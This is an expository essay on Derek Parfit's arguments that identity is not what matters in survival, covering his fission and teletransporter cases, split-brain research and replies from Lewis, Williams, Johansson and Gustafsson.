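# Parfit's fission and teletransporter cases: is identity what matters?

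## What does Parfit mean by saying that identity is not what matters?

Philosophers who study personal identity ask what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit also asked how much identity matters. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that a person has reason to care about some future person because of a psychological relation between them, which can hold even if they are not the same person. He therefore rejected the common assumption that, when people look ahead with hope or dread, what matters is whether they themselves will be there.

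Suppose that tomorrow you will divide into two people. Each will wake with your memories, character and plans, and go on to lead a separate life. You cannot be both of them, since they are two people and you are one, and nothing marks either as the real you. It seems to follow that you will no longer exist. Parfit thought that you should not fear this as you fear death, and that seeing why would change how you think about ordinary survival too.

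Parfit worked with imagined cases. In My Division, surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, and both of the people who wake up remember his life and have his character. In the teletransporter case, a scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in his brain and body while destroying them, and a machine on Mars then builds an exact copy, his Replica, out of new matter. In the Branch-Line Case, the scanner leaves him alive but damages his heart, so he has a few days left to live on Earth while his Replica is already living on Mars.

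### Sameness and its criteria

The word "same" can refer to two different relations. Two white billiard balls are qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but they are not numerically identical, because there are two of them. If someone paints one ball red, it is no longer qualitatively identical to the ball it was before, but it is still numerically the same ball. Friends who say that a man is "not the same person" since his accident mean that his character has changed, not that he has died and someone else has replaced him. Parfit's subject is numerical identity, which can hold only one to one.

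By a "criterion of identity", Parfit means an account of what this sameness consists in, not a way of detecting it. On the Physical Criterion, a person today is the same as some past person if and only if enough of the past person's brain still exists and is now the brain of the present person. On the Psychological Criterion, a chain of mental links, such as memories, must instead connect the two, and the chain must have the right kind of cause. Both criteria also require that the continuity not branch, because otherwise two later people could each qualify as the same person as the earlier one.

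The two criteria agree about nearly every actual life. They can disagree about the teletransporter, because the traveller's brain does not survive. A believer in the Physical Criterion will say that the traveller dies. A believer in the Psychological Criterion will say the same if they require the normal cause, a surviving brain, but will say that the traveller arrives on Mars if they accept any reliable cause. Parfit thought that nobody needs to settle this. He compared the case to an artificial eye that gives a blind man exactly the visual experiences he used to have. We may refuse to call this seeing, he argued, but it is just as good as seeing.

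### Connectedness, continuity and Relation R

Direct mental links connect an experience with a later memory of it, an intention with the act that carries it out, and earlier with later stages of a lasting belief, desire or trait. Psychological connectedness is the holding of such links, and it comes in degrees, from a single link to many thousands. Parfit called it strong when the number of links over any day is at least half the number that hold over a day in nearly every actual person's life. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

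The difference between connectedness and continuity shows up over a long life. Let A be a woman at eighty, B the same woman at forty, and C the same woman at eight, and let memory stand in for all the other links. A remembers B's life, and B remembered C's, but A remembers nothing of C's. A is therefore connected to B, and B to C, but A is not connected to C, so connectedness is not transitive. Continuity is transitive, since the chain through B joins A to C. Identity is also transitive, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C. So identity cannot consist in connectedness, though it might consist in continuity. Parfit noted in *Personal Identity* (1971) that the chain must run in one direction of time. Otherwise the two people who result from a division would count as continuous with each other through the person they both came from.

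Relation R is psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right kind of cause. Unlike identity, it can hold between one person and two later people.

Explaining identity through memory may be circular, an objection that goes back to Bishop Butler in the eighteenth century. If people can by definition remember only their own experiences, then memory presupposes identity and cannot help to explain it. Parfit answered with a wider notion, quasi-memory, which he took from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. Someone quasi-remembers an experience if she seems to remember it, somebody did have it, and her apparent memory depends causally on that experience in the right way. Parfit imagines that surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Italy, but she now seems to remember lightning striking a church tower in Venice, and Paul confirms that he saw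 it. She knows from the inside what Paul's experience was like without having been Paul. Ordinary memories are then quasi-memories of one's own past, and one can establish that Relation R holds before deciding who is identical to whom.

### The Reductionist View and its rivals

Both criteria are versions of what Parfit called the Reductionist View, that a person's identity over time just consists in more particular physical and psychological facts. Reductionists may add that one could describe those facts impersonally, without saying that anyone has the experiences. Parfit compared a person to a nation. France exists, but its existence just involves its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory.

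Many who reject this view believe that each person is a separately existing entity, such as a soul or a Cartesian ego, the purely mental thing that Descartes took himself to be. Others don't believe in such entities but still hold that identity is a further fact, beyond all the physical and psychological facts. Parfit thought this second position indefensible because he could not see what the further fact would consist in without such an entity.

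Reductionists accept that questions about identity can be empty. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. Is it the same club? If no rule covers the matter, someone who knows everything the members did already knows all the facts, and can only choose how to describe them. Few people believe that "Am I about to die?" could ever be empty in this way.

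Parfit uses the Combined Spectrum, a range of possible operations, to argue that identity is not always all or nothing. At the near end, surgeons do nothing to him. Further along, they replace more and more of his cells with cells modelled on those of Greta Garbo at thirty, and at the far end the person who wakes up is a copy of Garbo with nothing of him in her. He survives the first operation but not the last. Anyone who thinks that identity is always all or nothing must suppose that somewhere in between, a few extra cells make the difference between life and death, at a point that no experiment could locate. Parfit found this harder to believe than the Reductionist View. The argument assumes that mental life depends on the states of the brain, and he granted that the evidence might have shown otherwise. There would be a case for souls, for example, if people all over the world had detailed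 memories of Bronze Age lives and archaeologists kept confirming them.

### The thesis

Parfit claimed that Relation R, with any cause, fundamentally gives someone reason for the special concern she has about her own future. It does so even when it holds between her and two later people, in which case it cannot be identity. He allowed that physical continuity and bodily likeness might have some slight importance of their own. In ordinary lives identity and psychological continuity nearly always go together, so people don't have to ask which of them they care about.

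None of this makes survival unimportant. Parfit held that dividing is about as good as ordinary survival, which is reassuring only if ordinary survival is worth a good deal. But he also wrote in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons* (1987) that ordinary survival is "about as bad as being destroyed and having a Replica", since both lack the deep further fact that people hope for. Nor did he deny that persons exist. When he wrote in the same essay that the number of persons in a split-brain case is, in a sense, none, he meant only that there are no persons over and above brains, bodies and mental events.

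Parfit also had a practical motive, as Sauchelli explains in *Personal identity*. He wanted to undermine the Self-interest Theory, the view that each person's rational aim is for their own life to go as well as possible. In *A Response* (1987), he added that giving up our false beliefs about identity might change some of our emotions and moral principles.

### Before 1984

Parfit drew on older arguments about personal identity. John Locke had tied personal identity to consciousness of past actions, and Thomas Reid objected in 1785 that if the same consciousness could pass from one being to another, two or twenty beings might be the same person. In the 1950s Bernard Williams developed this objection by imagining a man who is psychologically continuous with the long-dead Guy Fawkes. If there could be one such man, there could be two, and they could not both be Fawkes. Williams concluded that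 even a single claimant would not be Fawkes, and that identity requires the same body. In 1967 David Wiggins described a case in which surgeons divide a person's brain between two bodies, so that each claimant has half of the original brain. In a note to *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit says that he took up philosophy almost entirely because of this case.

Williams had used duplication to argue that psychological continuity is not enough for identity. In a 1971 article, Parfit used it to argue that the importance people attach to identity really belongs to psychological continuity. The Gifford lecture *Identity and Continuity of Experience* quotes Terence Penelhum as saying that the article "largely transformed" the discussion within a few years. Parfit developed the argument fully in *Reasons and Persons*.

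### Split brains and the Physics Exam

The philosopher W. V. Quine had complained that science fiction stretches our words beyond the uses that past needs have fitted them for. Split-brain patients gave Parfit a real case. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres of the brain. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand and receives the opposite half of the visual field, so an experimenter can show something to one hemisphere alone and watch what the hand it controls does. Roger Sperry, who pioneered such tests, wrote of "two separate spheres of consciousness". In an example that Parfit takes from Thomas Nagel, a patient who was holding a pipe out of sight in his left hand began to write the word with that hand. After P and I, the writing sped up and turned into PENCIL. Then the same hand crossed out the ending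 and drew a pipe.

Parfit's best-known illustration is, in his words, a "simplified imaginary version" of the evidence. A patient looks at a screen whose left half is red and whose right half is blue. He is asked, in two written questions, which is the only colour he can see. One hand writes "Red" and the other writes "Blue", a result that no laboratory reported.

Parfit then extended it in the Physics Exam, where he imagines that he can disconnect his hemispheres at will by raising an eyebrow. With fifteen minutes left and two ways of tackling the last question, he divides his mind for ten minutes, works on one calculation with each hand, and reunites his mind to write up the better result. In each stream of consciousness he can see his other hand writing, much as he might see a neighbour's, but he is unaware of the thoughts behind it. Afterwards he remembers doing both calculations and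 being unaware, during each, of doing the other.

Parfit argued against the view that a person's experiences at any moment belong together because one person has them all. He held that there is only one person in the room during the ten minutes, because it would be extravagant to say that this person vanishes and two short-lived people replace him. Yet the person has two streams of experience. In one stream he is aware of a calculation, a cramped hand and the squeak of a neighbour's pen, all together, but of nothing in the other stream. These experiences can't be united by the fact that he has them all, because he is having the experiences in the other stream too. One could suppose that each stream has its own subject, which is not a person. Parfit preferred to say that several experiences can be objects of a single state of awareness, and that there are two such states while the person is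 divided. In the book he claimed that the case refutes the rival view. By 1987 he was more careful, and conceded that the split-brain argument "does not amount to a refutation", since a determined opponent can accept the extra subjects.

### Do the patients have two streams of consciousness?

Parfit treated the two streams as established fact. He considered the objection that the right hemisphere, which has little language, works without consciousness, and admitted that the cases would then "lose most of their interest". He answered that people who have lost the left hemisphere behave as the right hemisphere of a split-brain patient does, and nobody takes them for automata. That is a good reason to think that a right hemisphere can support consciousness on its own, but it leaves open whether there is a second stream when the left hemisphere is working beside it and the deeper connections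 are intact.

The most direct challenge came from Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*. Their two patients could not compare shapes shown on opposite sides of the visual field, so their perception was divided, as textbooks said. But the patients could respond to things on either side with either hand, or in speech. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) explain in *Visual integration across fixation* that the earlier study used an eye-tracker and many trials, and that accuracy did not depend on matching the hand to the side in any task. If that held for all patients, there would be little reason to expect one hand to write "Red" and the other "Blue".

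Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that the hemispheres may be cueing each other, for instance through tiny movements that one side of the brain produces and the other detects, so there need not be a single conscious agent in charge. Pinto and colleagues answer that such cues carry about one bit of information, too little for most of their tasks. In their newer experiments, on one patient, he did no better than chance at judging whether two shapes on opposite sides were the same, yet he was highly confident on 52 per cent of those trials, compared with 21 per cent when both shapes were on one side. He could combine two items when he had to handle them one after the other.

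More recent evidence favours the classical picture of disconnection. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three patients whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. When one of them was touched on a finger, she could point to the spot with the thumb of the same hand in all 26 trials, but could find the matching spot on the other hand in only 4 of 30. With an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing. A fourth patient, who had kept about a centimetre of the fibres, showed no disconnection. These bedside tests had few trials and were less controlled than Pinto's. The three patients had also had surgery within the previous three years, whereas many patients in the older literature had had much longer to learn to compensate for the cut, so both sets of results could be sound.

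Even a clean disconnection would leave the question about consciousness open, because the tests measure what a patient can report or act on. *How to Live in the Moment* describes a dispute over whether they bear on experience itself or only on access to information. *Split-Brain*, a joint review by de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), including both Pinto and Volz, concludes that the evidence cannot yet show whether these patients have one consciousness or two. Parfit's "fact" is therefore better described as a live hypothesis. The researchers also take seriously the possibility that two conscious agents share some of their experiences. One test they propose is to have each hemisphere silently make a free choice, through mental imagery that a brain scanner can decode, and to see whether the choices match.

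If this is false, Parfit's argument about the unity of consciousness is weakened most. Without real cases of division, an opponent can say that persons are indivisible and that the Physics Exam could never take place. Parfit himself identified this as a point where possibility matters. He would also lose one reply to believers in Cartesian egos, since he cited the patients as proof that psychological continuity can divide.

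The claim that identity is not what matters depends less on whether split-brain patients have divided consciousness. My Division, Parfit's fission case, requires that each half of a brain could sustain a person's mental life in a separate skull. As evidence, Parfit cites the many people who have survived with one working hemisphere after a stroke or an injury. Deep pathways may keep a split-brain patient's consciousness unified, but they could not connect two halves in different heads. Surgeons would also have to divide the lower brain. Parfit expected that this would never be possible without damage, but he considered the obstacle merely technical. His Combined Spectrum does not rely on divided consciousness.

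## Does dividing one person into two show that identity is not what matters?

Parfit built My Division in steps, and anyone who rejects his conclusion has to say which step goes wrong. Suppose first that he has a healthy brain in a dying body, while his identical twin has a dying brain in a healthy body. Surgeons move Parfit's brain into his twin's body. Parfit argued that he is the surviving recipient, not a dead organ donor. People survive with a new heart or new lungs, and receiving a whole new body is the limiting case. Both the Physical and Psychological Criteria imply that he survives, since the man who wakes up has all of Parfit's brain and remembers his life.

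One objection is that some traits of character may need a suitable body. Parfit borrowed an answer from the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who imagined a six-year-old girl with the character of Winston Churchill. Such a girl is conceivable, though she would seem outrageous at first. At most, the objection shows that the new body must be of a certain kind, and an identical twin's body is surely of that kind.

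The next step is that a person can survive with half a brain, as people who have lost the use of one hemisphere do, though some of them had to relearn speech. Parfit assumes that each of his own hemispheres has the full range of abilities, so he would have nothing to relearn. *The unimportance of identity* combines the two steps in what Parfit calls the Single Case, where surgeons transplant one half of his brain into his twin's body and destroy the other half. He thinks it clear that he would survive. Neither the transplant nor the loss of half his brain seems to make the other more dangerous, in the way that losing one kidney makes it fatal to lose the second.

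In the final case, the second half survives too. Parfit now imagines that he is an identical triplet, and that his body and both his brothers' brains are dying. Surgeons put half of his brain into each brother's body, and each of the two people who wake up believes that he is Parfit. Philosophers often call them Lefty and Righty, after the halves they received.

### Neither, one, the other or both

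If Parfit is neither Lefty nor Righty, he has ceased to exist. Yet he would have survived if the surgeons had destroyed one half of his brain, and the only difference is that they saved it. Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" Anyone who thinks identity is what matters must also regard this outcome as about as bad as death, which is hard to believe.

Nothing could make Parfit Lefty rather than Righty, because the two halves of his brain are exactly alike, and the two resulting people are also exactly alike at first. Performing the operation would not help anyone find out which one he was. Lefty would feel sure that he was Parfit, but he would know that Righty felt equally sure, so he would have no reason to trust his own conviction.

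He cannot simply be each of them, because they are two people and he is one. Parfit considered some subtler ways of saying that he survives as both:

- Lefty and Righty might be a single person with two bodies and a divided mind. But they could live at opposite ends of the Earth, forget a good deal, and meet years later as strangers over a game of tennis. We would have to say that one person was playing against himself without knowing it.
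- They might be two people who together make up a third, as the Pope's three crowns together form one crown. But suppose they fight a duel and one is killed. Was that a murder, a suicide or both, and how many people are left?
- Each might have been Parfit before the operation, though neither is afterwards. But then whatever happened to Parfit happened to each of them, so if he ceased to exist, they did too. Two people are nevertheless walking about, and Parfit counts five people in the story.

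He thought all these proposals distort our concept of a person too much. The last one might work if identity could hold at one time and lapse at another, but he thought this was radically different from how we now think.

Someone who believes in Cartesian egos can insist that one answer is true. Parfit's ego might wake up in Lefty's body by chance, just as some people think fundamental particles behave randomly. But on this view nobody could discover which body the ego had entered, or whether it had survived at all.

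### How an empty question can have a best answer

In 1881 the French Socialist Party split in two. Did it cease to exist, or did it continue as one of the new parties? As with the club that stopped meeting, someone could know everything that happened and still not have an answer. Parfit took the same view of his own division. There will be two people, each with half of his brain and psychologically continuous with him. Saying that he will be Lefty, Righty or neither describes the same outcome in different ways, so the question of which description is right is empty.

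Yet Parfit also said that "neither" is the best description. This puzzled the philosopher Anthony Brueckner, who did not see how one answer could be best if none fits the facts better than another. In *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, Parfit (1993) replied that he had not meant that "neither" was true. He was recommending a way to extend our concept of a person, which does not cover the case. Saying that the original person is Lefty would be arbitrary, and saying that he is both people would break the logic of identity or distort the concept of a person. That leaves "neither", which also conveniently lets us speak of three people.

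Parfit added that he could not rely on this recommendation while still arguing that identity is not what matters. If identity did matter, "neither" would wrongly imply that dividing is as bad as dying, and would not be the best description. Saying that the person who divides does not survive is harmless only after we have stopped treating this as bad news.

### The argument

Stripped of the surgery, the argument in Parfit's reply has two premises:

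1. Identity is one-one. One person cannot be identical with two different people.
2. What matters in survival need not be one-one. In My Division, Parfit's relation to each of the resulting people contains everything that matters.

Therefore identity cannot be what matters.

Nobody disputes the first premise, so the argument depends on the second, which the Single Case supports. There, Parfit's relation to the one survivor is ordinary survival, so it contains whatever matters. In My Division, his relation to Lefty is the same in itself, since Lefty has the same half of his brain, the same memories and the same character as that survivor. The only difference is that Righty also exists, and it is hard to say what could be missing from Parfit's relation to Lefty.

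Brueckner objected that Parfit assumed that Relation R is what matters, which was part of what he had to prove. But Relation R appears in neither premise. Peter Unger thinks that what matters is the survival of enough of one's brain to support minimal mental functioning, and Lefty and Righty each have that. Someone with this view could therefore accept both premises, though Unger himself would not, because he thinks that division brings a regrettable "loss of focus". Since Lefty and Righty have parts of the original brain, however, My Division cannot show that a copy made of new matter would be just as good. Parfit admitted that he needed a separate argument for that.

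Brueckner also suspected that Parfit was arguing in a circle, using the indeterminacy of identity to show that identity does not matter and then giving up the indeterminacy. Parfit answered that his argument needs only the claim that it is not true that he would be either Lefty or Righty. This claim holds whether he would be neither or the question has no answer. Mark Johnston, another critic, thought the argument works only if Parfit would be neither.

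### Can it matter that there is only one of you?

A defender of identity can object that fission lacks uniqueness. Parfit put this objection as the formula PI = R + U, where PI is personal identity, R is Relation R, and U is the fact that R holds between one person now and only one person later. Perhaps R has great value when U holds but none when it doesn't.

Parfit replied that U makes no difference to the intrinsic nature of his relation to Lefty, and that "what matters most must be the intrinsic nature of this relation". The argument depends on this second claim, which is doubtful as a general principle about value. A world record in running is worth less to its holder once someone else has equalled it, although her own run has not changed. So one has to ask whether survival is like a record in this respect, and what exactly would be lost if there were a second survivor.

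Parfit listed both losses and gains from division. It might be uncanny to live in a world with someone exactly like oneself. He wanted above all to write a certain book, and it would be pointless for both Lefty and Righty to write it. The woman he loved would love them both, but could not give each of them her undivided attention. On the other hand, he wanted to be both a novelist and a philosopher, and each of the two could take up one career and be glad of the other's success. Together they would also have twice as many years to live. Parfit thought that regarding division as death is like regarding a drug that doubles one's lifespan as fatal. The only difference is that in division the extra years run side by side.

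These losses look like reasons to prefer ordinary survival, and some people might weigh them more heavily than Parfit did, but they do not look like reasons to dread division as one dreads death. Parfit made the same point with an imagined community in which every birth produces twins and a child who loses its sibling suffers psychological harm, so people think it very important for each child to have a twin. When some couples begin to have triplets, these children have no twin, but it would be silly to mourn for them, because what mattered was having at least one sibling.

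### Being someone who is alive then

Parfit's argument refutes the claim that identity is what matters only if the claim means what he took it to mean. Gustafsson (2017), in *The unimportance of being any future person*, distinguishes two readings of the claim, both about prudential concern, the kind that people have for their own future well-being.

- On the strong reading, a person has reason for prudential concern about the well-being of a particular future person if and only if she is that person.
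- On the weak reading, a person has reason for prudential concern about somebody's well-being at a future time if and only if she is identical with someone who is alive at that time.

My Division refutes the strong reading if we accept that Parfit has reason to care in this way about both Lefty and Righty, since he cannot be both. But Parfit seems to have been mainly targeting the weak reading, because he was attacking the belief that what matters is whether anyone alive in the future will be oneself. Jens Johansson pointed out that the weak reading can still hold in this case. Suppose it is definitely true that Parfit is one of the two, but indeterminate which. Then someone alive after the operation is Parfit, as the weak reading requires. *Does Indeterminacy Matter?* (2013), a reply to Johansson, describes this indeterminacy view as a position that Parfit had ignored.

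"Lefty or Righty" can be true even when neither name is definitely right. Consider a paint on the border between red and orange. Wherever we draw the line, the paint falls on one side or the other, so it is true that it is red or orange, though nothing settles which. Johansson's proposal is attractive because it fits the thought that a double success is not a failure, and it avoids choosing arbitrarily between Lefty and Righty. It differs from Parfit's own view, on which it is indeterminate even whether the original person is one of the two.

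Gustafsson closes this gap by letting one of the two die first. Years after the operation Righty dies, and Lefty lives on as an old man, whom Gustafsson calls Old Lefty. The extended argument runs like this:

1. Old Lefty is the same person as Lefty, since he has only grown older in the ordinary way.
2. Apart from Old Lefty, nobody alive at this late date is Parfit, or is someone about whom Parfit had reason for prudential concern before the operation. (If this seems doubtful, suppose that Old Lefty is the last person on Earth.)
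3. Before the operation, Parfit had reason for prudential concern about Old Lefty.
4. By the weak reading, Parfit must then be identical with someone alive at the late date, who can only be Old Lefty.
5. So Parfit is Lefty. And since he cannot be both, he is not Righty.

The third claim rests on the same reasoning as the point about double success. If the surgeons had destroyed the right half of the brain, Parfit would clearly have had reason to care about the old man Lefty would become. The fact that Righty also lived for a while can hardly take that reason away.

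The conclusion is hard to accept because the operation treated both halves alike. Righty might live for decades and die only moments before the other, and that small difference would determine which of them had been Parfit all along.

Johansson's best reply is probably to deny the third claim. He could say that if it is indeterminate whether Parfit is Old Lefty, it is also indeterminate whether Parfit had reason to care about Old Lefty. But then Righty's years of healthy life would weaken Parfit's reason to care about Lefty's old age, which seems at least as hard to believe as the claim that a double success is a failure. Another reply is that a person has reason to care about anyone as long as it is not false that they are the same person. Gustafsson answers that this abandons the common-sense idea that prudential concern is concern for oneself. He seems right, so the extended argument refutes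 the weak reading if one accepts the reasoning about double success.

### David Lewis's two people

David Lewis agreed with Parfit that psychological continuity and connectedness are what matter, but thought that identity could be what matters too. He treated a person as a series of person-stages, and held that two people can share some of their stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. If S is the shared stage before the operation, and S1 and S2 are the two later stages, then one person, C1, consists of S and S1, and the other, C2, consists of S and S2. On this account, there were two people all along, and the operation separates them without dividing anyone.

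It seems wrong to say that two people are in the hospital bed before the surgery. Lewis could still count one person there, by counting people as one while they share a stage. In *Survival and Identity*, Uzquiano calls this counting by tensed identity.

Lewis then compared two relations between stages. Two stages are R-related if the right psychological links join them, and I-related if they belong to a single person. In this case S is R-related to both S1 and S2. It is also I-related to both, since it shares C1 with one and C2 with the other. S1 and S2 are not related to each other in either way. The two relations therefore coincide, and Lewis concluded that nobody has to choose between identity and Relation R.

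In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit objects to Lewis's argument by asking, "Isn't this the wrong person?" Before the operation, C1's present stage is S, which is R-related to S2. If Relation R is what matters, S2 stands to C1 in the relation that matters for C1's survival. But S2 is a stage of C2, who is a different person from C1. Lewis had shown that stages joined by Relation R always belong to the same person, but to show that identity is what matters to C1, he needed that person to be C1.

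Parfit also thought it strange to count two people where we would ordinarily see one, merely because of a later division. That would be like saying that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, made the objection as sharp as he could. Let C1 die soon after the operation while C2 lives for many years, and let S be a stage at which they know that this operation is coming and want to survive. C2 gets what he wanted. Does C1? Lewis conceded that if C1 had wanted C1 to survive, he would not get it. But he denied that C1 could have had that desire. S does the thinking for both men, and one thought cannot be a selfish wish on behalf of C1 and at the same time a selfish wish on behalf of C2. The nearest they can come to the ordinary desire is a plural one, and there are two of those:

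- Weak: let at least one of us survive.
- Strong: let all of us survive.

C2's long life fulfils the weak desire but not the strong one. The two men share all their desires at this stage, so if failing to fulfil the strong desire deprived C1 of what matters, it would also deprive C2, and C2 clearly has what matters.

If they don't know that they are going to divide, they will think "let me survive", as anyone would. Lewis held that nothing can fulfil this wish, because "me" wrongly presupposes that there is only one of them. Yet C2 gets what he wanted, so Lewis concluded that both also had the weak plural desire without being aware of it, and that the rest of us have it too. To test this, he used an example from a novel by Justin Leiber, in which an insurance company records your mind from time to time and, if you die, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. On his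 account, the person who wakes up is not the person who died after making the recording, so if the insurance would still satisfy you, your desire is mainly the weak one.

The postscript shows that Lewis's view is consistent, but it gives up much of what he had set out to save. Roache (2010), in *Fission, cohabitation, and the concern for future survival*, describes the ordinary desire as a desire to have futures ourselves. C1 has no long future and must be content with someone else's. If that is good enough, then identity is not what C1 needed, which is close to Parfit's view.

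### Williams's two requirements

Bernard Williams, who had used duplication to attack psychological accounts of identity, also set out what a good account would have to be like. Parfit states his two requirements as follows:

1. Only the intrinsic features of my relation to a future person can settle whether he will be me. What happens to anyone else must make no difference.
2. Because identity has great significance, it cannot depend on a trivial fact.

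The usual response to duplication is to add a clause against branching, but this violates both requirements. Suppose the teletransporter sends Parfit's data to Mars, where his Replica wakes up, and we count this Replica as Parfit. If scientists on Io, a moon of Jupiter, later use the same data to make a second Replica, the clause implies that Parfit ceases to exist at that moment, though nobody on Mars would notice any change.

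Williams hoped that a physical account would do better, because when a body splits, the split is part of that body's own history. Parfit replied with a version of My Division. A surgeon divides his brain and sends the halves to his brothers, Jack and Bill, in different wings of a hospital. If someone drops Bill's half on the concrete floor, Parfit wakes up in Jack's body. If both transplants succeed, he wakes up in neither body. So whether he lives on in Jack's wing depends on whether there is an accident in Bill's.

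One could instead require that the future person have more than half of the original brain. Two people could not both meet this condition, so it satisfies the first requirement. But then a difference of a few cells can determine whether somebody lives or dies, which violates the second requirement. The condition also implies that a man has died if an injury disables slightly more than half of his brain, even if his mental life goes on exactly as before.

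Parfit concluded that no plausible criterion of identity can meet both requirements, unless we are something like Cartesian egos. He then applied the requirements to what matters instead of identity. Whether his relation to the man in Jack's body contains what matters depends only on that relation, so the answer is the same whatever happens to Bill's half of the brain. If both transplants succeed, we can no longer call the relation identity, but Parfit thought that only its name has changed. For example, the men in Jack's and Bill's bodies could both still deserve punishment for Parfit's crimes, though he left open whether each should serve the full sentence or only half of it.

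Parfit also claimed that Relation R, unlike identity, never fails to hold because of a trivial difference. This is not quite true of psychological continuity as he defined it, because continuity breaks if the number of psychological connections over a single day falls just below half the normal number. But connectedness would then be almost as strong as before, and since Relation R includes both connectedness and continuity, almost nothing that matters would be lost.

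Williams's first requirement also makes it harder to defend identity by appealing to uniqueness. The requirement is plausible because we feel that a person's survival should not depend on what happens to strangers in another wing. But anyone who thinks a second survivor would deprive the first of everything that matters must say that it does.

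## Is being replaced by a replica about as good as surviving?

In My Division, Lefty and Righty each wake up with half of Parfit's brain. In the teletransporter case, no part of the traveller's brain reaches Mars, so the case tests whether someone can have what matters without any physical continuity.

Parfit tells the story in the first person. He has been to Mars before, but only by spaceship, which takes weeks. He is nervous, though his wife has often used the teletransporter and there is nothing wrong with her. He presses a green button, loses consciousness, and seems to wake a moment later in a different cubicle. About an hour has passed, of which the radio message took only three minutes to reach Mars. His new body even has the cut on the lip from that morning's shave. Parfit calls this Simple Teletransportation.

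Several years and many trips later, he presses the button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that a new scanner records his blueprint without destroying him, and that in an hour he can talk to himself on Mars over an intercom. A man in a white coat then tells him that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will probably die within days. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case. The Replica tries to console the man on Earth with the same thoughts that the man recently offered a dying friend, but he finds little comfort in them. The Replica loves his wife, will help to bring up his children and will finish his book. Parfit admits that this is a little better than simply dying. But the Replica feels nothing when the man on Earth pinches himself, and will live for another forty years after that man is dead.

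Some people who think of the simple trip as a way of travelling change their minds at this point. The man on Mars seems to be someone else, and a machine made him just as it made all the earlier arrivals. Perhaps those trips killed the traveller too, and the wife at breakfast was only the latest in a series of copies. Parfit claimed that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, whatever we call the person on Mars, and that even the dying man on Earth has almost everything that matters. He did not try to prove that the Replica is the traveller.

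### The right kind of cause

Relation R needs "the right kind of cause", and Parfit considered three versions of this condition:

- Narrow: the normal cause, which includes the continued existence of the brain.
- Wide: any reliable cause.
- Widest: any cause.

A reliable teletransporter satisfies the wide version but not the narrow one. If the machine usually fails but happens to work for you, it satisfies only the widest version.

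Even the widest version requires some causal link. Suppose a fall knocks a climber unconscious, and his companion later tells him what the companion had shouted just before it. Years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but his apparent memory comes from the companion's story, so it is not a real memory. Parfit used the example to show that real memories need the normal cause. The apparent memory would fail the widest test too, since the climber's experience of hearing the shout played no part in producing it. A Replica's apparent memories do come from the traveller's experiences, through the traces they left in his brain and that the scanner recorded.

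Parfit begins his argument for accepting any cause of psychological continuity by asking why people single out the brain. Few people would mind a transplanted kidney that worked as well as the old one. The brain seems different because it carries a person's memories, character and intentions. If that is why it matters, a brain that no longer carried them would matter no more than a kidney, and an exact duplicate that did carry them would be as good as the original.

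Parfit could agree that the Replica is not the traveller. But if there are no souls, this fact is just the lack of physical continuity, which means that Relation R has an abnormal cause. The question is then how much an abnormal cause matters, and Parfit answered that "It is the effect which matters." If a treatment usually fails but completely cures a few patients, those few are as healthy as they would be if it always worked. Similarly, an unreliable teletransporter gives you a good reason to take the spaceship, but if you use the machine and it works, you have lost nothing important. If the machine is reliable, Parfit thought, it would be irrational to pay much more for the spaceship.

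Yet people often care about where a thing came from. Many would refuse to exchange a wedding ring for an exact copy. Parfit discussed this example, and allowed that a mild preference for keeping one's own brain might be a similar sentimental wish, which is not irrational. He said it would be irrational to care a great deal, but it is not clear why. People care a great deal about particular things, and even more about particular people. A widower might not accept an exact copy of his wife as making up for her death, and it isn't obvious that he would be mistaken. Parfit's comparison with artificial eyes doesn't settle this, because we value eyes for what they let us see. The dispute is about whether we should value our own survival as we value eyesight or as we value a spouse.

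Parfit used another example to argue that our reactions to such cases rest on a belief about identity, not about causes. In this version of the Branch-Line Case, he committed a crime before the scan. The police catch his Replica, whom he calls Backup, and a judge imposes a life sentence because Backup has all the normal psychological connections to the criminal. Backup protests that he cannot deserve punishment for something Parfit did before Backup existed. Most of us would agree with him. But on the Reductionist View, Backup differs from the guilty man only in that his connections to the criminal have an unusual cause. Parfit thought few people would call Backup innocent for that reason. They would say he is innocent because he isn't Parfit, as if this were a separate and more important fact. Parfit concluded that they believe in the further fact. He added that if only this fact could make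 people deserve punishment, nobody ever deserves it.

This is probably right about many people, but a critic of Parfit could say that history does matter to guilt. A person is responsible for what he did, and Backup has done nothing except wake up on Mars.

*You Survive Teletransportation* goes further than Parfit did by arguing that teletransportation does not differ in any relevant way from ordinary survival, so anyone who survives ordinary life also survives the trip. The drawback is that we may have little prudential reason to care about surviving in either way.

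### What the Replica never learns

After the scan, the man on Earth goes on having experiences that his Replica on Mars does not share. The Replica is psychologically continuous with the man who pressed the button that morning, but not with the man now talking to him over the intercom.

Parfit compared this with something that had happened to him. He had taken sleeping pills that left him awake for an hour, and the next morning he could not remember the second half of it. (He called this retrograde amnesia, though doctors would normally call it anterograde, since the lost period comes after the dose.) During that half hour he was on a psychological branch line, which ended when he fell asleep. If he solved a practical problem in that time, he had to write himself a letter, as he would to someone else, because he would not remember his decision in the morning. He once found such a letter under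 his razor and had no memory of writing it.

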